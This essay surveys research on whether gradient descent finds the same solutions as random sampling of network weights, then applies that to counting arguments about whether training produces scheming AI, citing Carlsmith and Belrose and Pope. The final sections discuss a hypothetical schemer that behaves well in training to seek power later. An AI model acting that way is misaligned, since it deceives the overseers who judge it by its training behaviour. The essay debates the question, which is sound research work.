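In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared trained networks with random ones that fit the same data. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images from the standard MNIST collection. They did this a million times from different random weights, stopping each time when the network got every training image right. They then recorded how each network labelled the same 100 new images, and treated each possible list of labels as a different function. There are about 10³⁰ such lists.

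Guessing weights until a network fits 10,000 images would take far too long, so the researchers sampled from a Gaussian process instead. A Gaussian process is an exact description of random networks' outputs only if the networks are infinitely wide.

Training and random sampling had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random samples. The average error was similar, at 1.88% for training and 1.61% for sampling. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the main source of inductive bias is the way weights map to functions, rather than stochastic gradient descent.

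Some of this agreement would occur between any two accurate methods. Both methods here got about two images in 100 wrong, and some images were much harder than others, so they would often produce the same few lists. We also learn little from the experiment about how the methods would compare on unfamiliar kinds of input.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, avoided the approximation by training networks without gradients. One of their methods, guess and check, draws random weights until the network fits the training data. With small training sets, the gradient-free methods were about as accurate on new data as stochastic gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that good solutions take up more of parameter space than bad ones.

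*Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that this result still holds with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions.

### Separating the architecture from the optimiser

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the earlier study's choice of starting weights had put gradient descent at a disadvantage. Using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, they collected 2,000 networks by gradient descent and 2,000 by guessing weights. With starting weights drawn from between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, the trained networks scored 83.6% on new images and the guessed ones 82.8%. With a standard, better-scaled initialisation, the trained networks scored 96.3%.

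Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero once the network labels every training image correctly. The gradients are then tiny, and training nearly stops. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change which label these ReLU networks output.

Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from guessed networks that already fitted every training image. Further training almost always made these networks more accurate on new images, so gradient descent tended to move away from typical solutions.

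Making the networks wider improved the trained ones but hardly affected the guessed ones, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Making the networks deeper generally harmed the guessed ones and either harmed the trained ones or made no difference, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. But depth doesn't always harm guessed networks. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, guess and check gets worse with width but better with depth.

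These experiments used at most 32 training images. Pakman and colleagues summarise a study by Yang and others, which found that with larger training sets, typical solutions were often as good as trained ones. Pakman and colleagues therefore tested training sets of sizes in between, using networks in which every weight was either −1 or +1. The networks had to tell ten kinds of image apart, with up to 600 training images. Guess and check is impractical with 600 images, because random guesses would label them all correctly with probability 10⁻⁶⁰⁰.

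They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which moves through parameter space by changing a few weights at a time. Each visit to a network adds a penalty for returning to networks with the same accuracy, which pushes the algorithm towards accuracies that few networks have. The penalties needed to even out the visits show how common each accuracy is.

The table shows results for their basic network, which had about 76,000 weights. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training images. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes.

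| Data | Training images | Random | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

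Networks trained by gradient descent were more accurate than random ones at every training-set size. Pakman and colleagues conclude that this advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows, but the evidence for that is weaker than the gaps in accuracy suggest. The gaps in the table shrink, though in a deeper network on MNIST the gap rose from 8.3 to 12.6 percentage points between 300 and 600 images. But there is less room for a gap as accuracy rises. The last column shows the error of random networks divided by that of trained ones, and on MNIST this ratio increased as the training set grew.

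Volume therefore roughly predicts what training finds on simple image tasks. Gradient descent also has its own biases, which can make a large difference when data are scarce.

### Functions with no volume at all

A set of weights can be so thin that it has no volume. Similarly, a line across a square contains infinitely many points but has no area, so a random point in the square has zero probability of landing on it. Mathematicians say that such sets have measure zero.

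Kövér and colleagues proved that the set of weights with which a transformer computes parity on all long strings has measure zero, and that the same is true for merely returning the first bit. For both tasks, they require the outputs for the two answers to stay a fixed distance apart. They also set ε, the small constant in layer normalisation, to zero, because no transformer meets this requirement otherwise.

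The proof again uses sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that would each change the answer. In a long string, a flip can change the answer only if layer normalisation strongly amplifies its effect. That happens only when the entries of the vector being normalised are almost equal, which is rare with random weights if the vector has many entries. So for any one long string, a random transformer's answer is very unlikely to depend on any single bit.

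The theorem extends this to many strings at once. With vectors of D dimensions and L layers, a random transformer almost surely has at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings with sensitivity zero, for every large enough length N. With D = 65 and L = 4, that is N³ strings. Parity and the first-bit function have none, because every string has a bit whose flip changes the answer. Having so many of these strings is a bias of transformers, since a Boolean function chosen uniformly at random has about a 37% chance of having none.

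Majority has an enormous number of strings with sensitivity zero, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights for majority have positive measure. As evidence, they cite their transformers' success in learning majority on 100-bit strings. But transformers learned the first-bit function equally well, and its weights have measure zero.

A step in the paper's own proof also seems to contradict the conjecture, at least when the vectors are wide enough compared with the number of layers. If we choose, for each length, one string with almost equal numbers of ones and zeros, a transformer that computes majority must change its answer when certain bits of that string flip. But the proof shows that, for any string chosen in advance, the probability that a transformer with random weights does this tends to zero as the length grows. Weights that compute majority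 at every length must do this at every length, so they would have measure zero too.

The hand-written majority network shows why one might expect this. It compares the fraction of ones with ½. If the threshold is 0.501 instead, the network wrongly rejects a 1,001-bit string with 501 ones. A threshold closer to ½ still fails on longer strings, and only exactly ½ works at every length.

### Does measure zero mean unlearnable?

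Kövér and colleagues describe functions without enough of these strings as "provably unlearnable". Their theorem covers random weights, however, and training moves the weights.

A model with one weight shows the difference. Suppose the model is wx, the target is 2x and the loss is (w − 2)². The solution w = 2 has measure zero, so a random starting weight has zero probability of being exactly 2. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 still approaches 2 from every starting weight, because each step multiplies the error w − 2 by 0.8. After 100 steps, the error is about five billion times smaller.

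The relevant quantity is the share of starting weights from which training leads to the function. Mingard and colleagues call this the size of the function's basin of attraction. In this example, the solution is a single point, but its basin is the whole line.

To extend their argument from random weights to trained ones, Kövér and colleagues compare training to Bayesian inference, in which no amount of data can raise a probability that starts at zero. They acknowledge that training isn't exactly Bayesian inference. They also note that their results apply only to sufficiently long strings, and the theorem doesn't give a minimum length.

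The one-weight model never reaches 2 exactly in a finite number of steps, but its small error hardly matters. For majority, a small error in the threshold is harmless up to some length but causes failures beyond it. The measure-zero result is therefore a good reason to doubt that training will find weights that work at every length, but not to expect failure at a particular length. It also can't explain why transformers learned the first-bit function but not parity on 100-bit strings, since it applies equally to both. The steepness of the loss surface around parity solutions explains this better.

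### Counting goals

In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith considers whether training might produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. One argument for expecting this is based on counting. A model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training helps it pursue that goal later. "More" schemers therefore get high reward, so other things equal, we should expect training to select one.

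Carlsmith prefers a looser version, which he admits is "not especially principled". He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so without some reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict overfitting. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. Almost every function that fits the 992 problems is wrong on nearly all the others, yet the network generalised.

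Parameter space also contains the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded networks for failing on held-out data. The networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new examples, where chance is 50%. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. They also doubt that an AI will have a separate goal, like the corridor planner's reward map, that could be counted. They expect training to produce more specialised networks, for which a "goal" is just a summary of behaviour. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

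Their reply refutes any argument that goes directly from the number of functions to what training will find, but it is weaker evidence about goals. A schemer would also do well on new examples like those in training, so good test scores don't rule one out. Networks that generalise well to familiar kinds of input can still fail on unfamiliar ones, as the CoinRun agents did when the coin moved.

### Counting with weights

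Some commenters on the essay accept that counting functions is wrong and propose counting parameter settings instead. Simple functions correspond to more settings than complex ones, so this count predicts that networks generalise. The commenters argue that it still favours unintended goals.

One commenter compares a goal to a string of bits. If there is room for 20 bits and a goal needs only 5, the other 15 can be anything, so 32,768 settings give that goal. If a goal needs 12 bits, only 256 settings give it. On this view, counting arguments and simplicity arguments are the same. The intended goal is at a disadvantage if it takes many bits to specify, or if many other goals are about as simple.

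Another commenter asks what the counting adds once simplicity determines the weights. Suppose a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost all guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The commenter also points out that countless strange goals would have fitted the CoinRun levels where the coin had been moved, but training on those levels didn't produce them.

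Defenders of the counting argument reply that the CoinRun agent couldn't scheme. An agent that understands its training and plans ahead, they argue, would give the right answers whatever its long-term goal, because doing so serves any such goal. Varied training data therefore wouldn't rule out any of these goals. If they are right, the argument depends on whether a model becomes a capable strategist before training has settled its goals, and we can't determine that by counting goals.

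A weighting that penalises long computations could also favour honest models over schemers, because deception takes extra computation. A deceptive model has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling. One of the argument's defenders accepts this but thinks the effect may be tiny, because a powerful AI would be able to plan deception anyway.

### Which distribution should we count over?

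*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, which asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. The question has no answer until we specify how to choose the chord. Similarly, the share of AIs with dangerous goals depends on what one treats as equally likely.

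For neural networks, the initialisation supplies the missing distribution, and we can do the count for the corridor example. The agent's reward was a for the coin and b for the last cell, and training required only that a + b = 1. With the coin in cell 2, an agent in cell 3 goes the wrong way if a is below about 0.47. If a and b start as independent, normally distributed numbers with a standard deviation of 1, then 49% of the settings that fit the training data send the agent the wrong way. With a standard deviation of 0.01, about 0.01% do, because a and b are then nearly equal and the coin is closer.

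Gradient descent gives exactly the same percentages because it leaves a − b unchanged, and a − b is independent of a + b for these normal distributions. So volume predicts the trained goal here, but the prediction depends on the scale of the starting weights. In larger networks, gradient descent needn't match the volume, as Peleg and Hein's experiments show.

In the discussion under the 2026 post, one commenter argues that friendly goals would be a tiny share under almost any reasonable distribution, unless someone builds very specific information into it. The post's author replies that this is itself a counting argument, about distributions instead of goals, and offers an analogy from biology. Perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, but evolution produces legs easily. The author accepts that counting provides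 some evidence, but says this evidence is weaker the further the counting is from how people actually train AI systems.

The commenter agrees that most of the work is in estimating how training changes the initial odds. For language models, this includes both pretraining on text and later training, which starts from the pretrained weights rather than random ones. Neither side measures how much of a large model's parameter space any goal takes up. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes measuring the volume around a trained network in which behaviour stays nearly the same. This covers only one neighbourhood of parameter space, but a goal could correspond to many separate regions.
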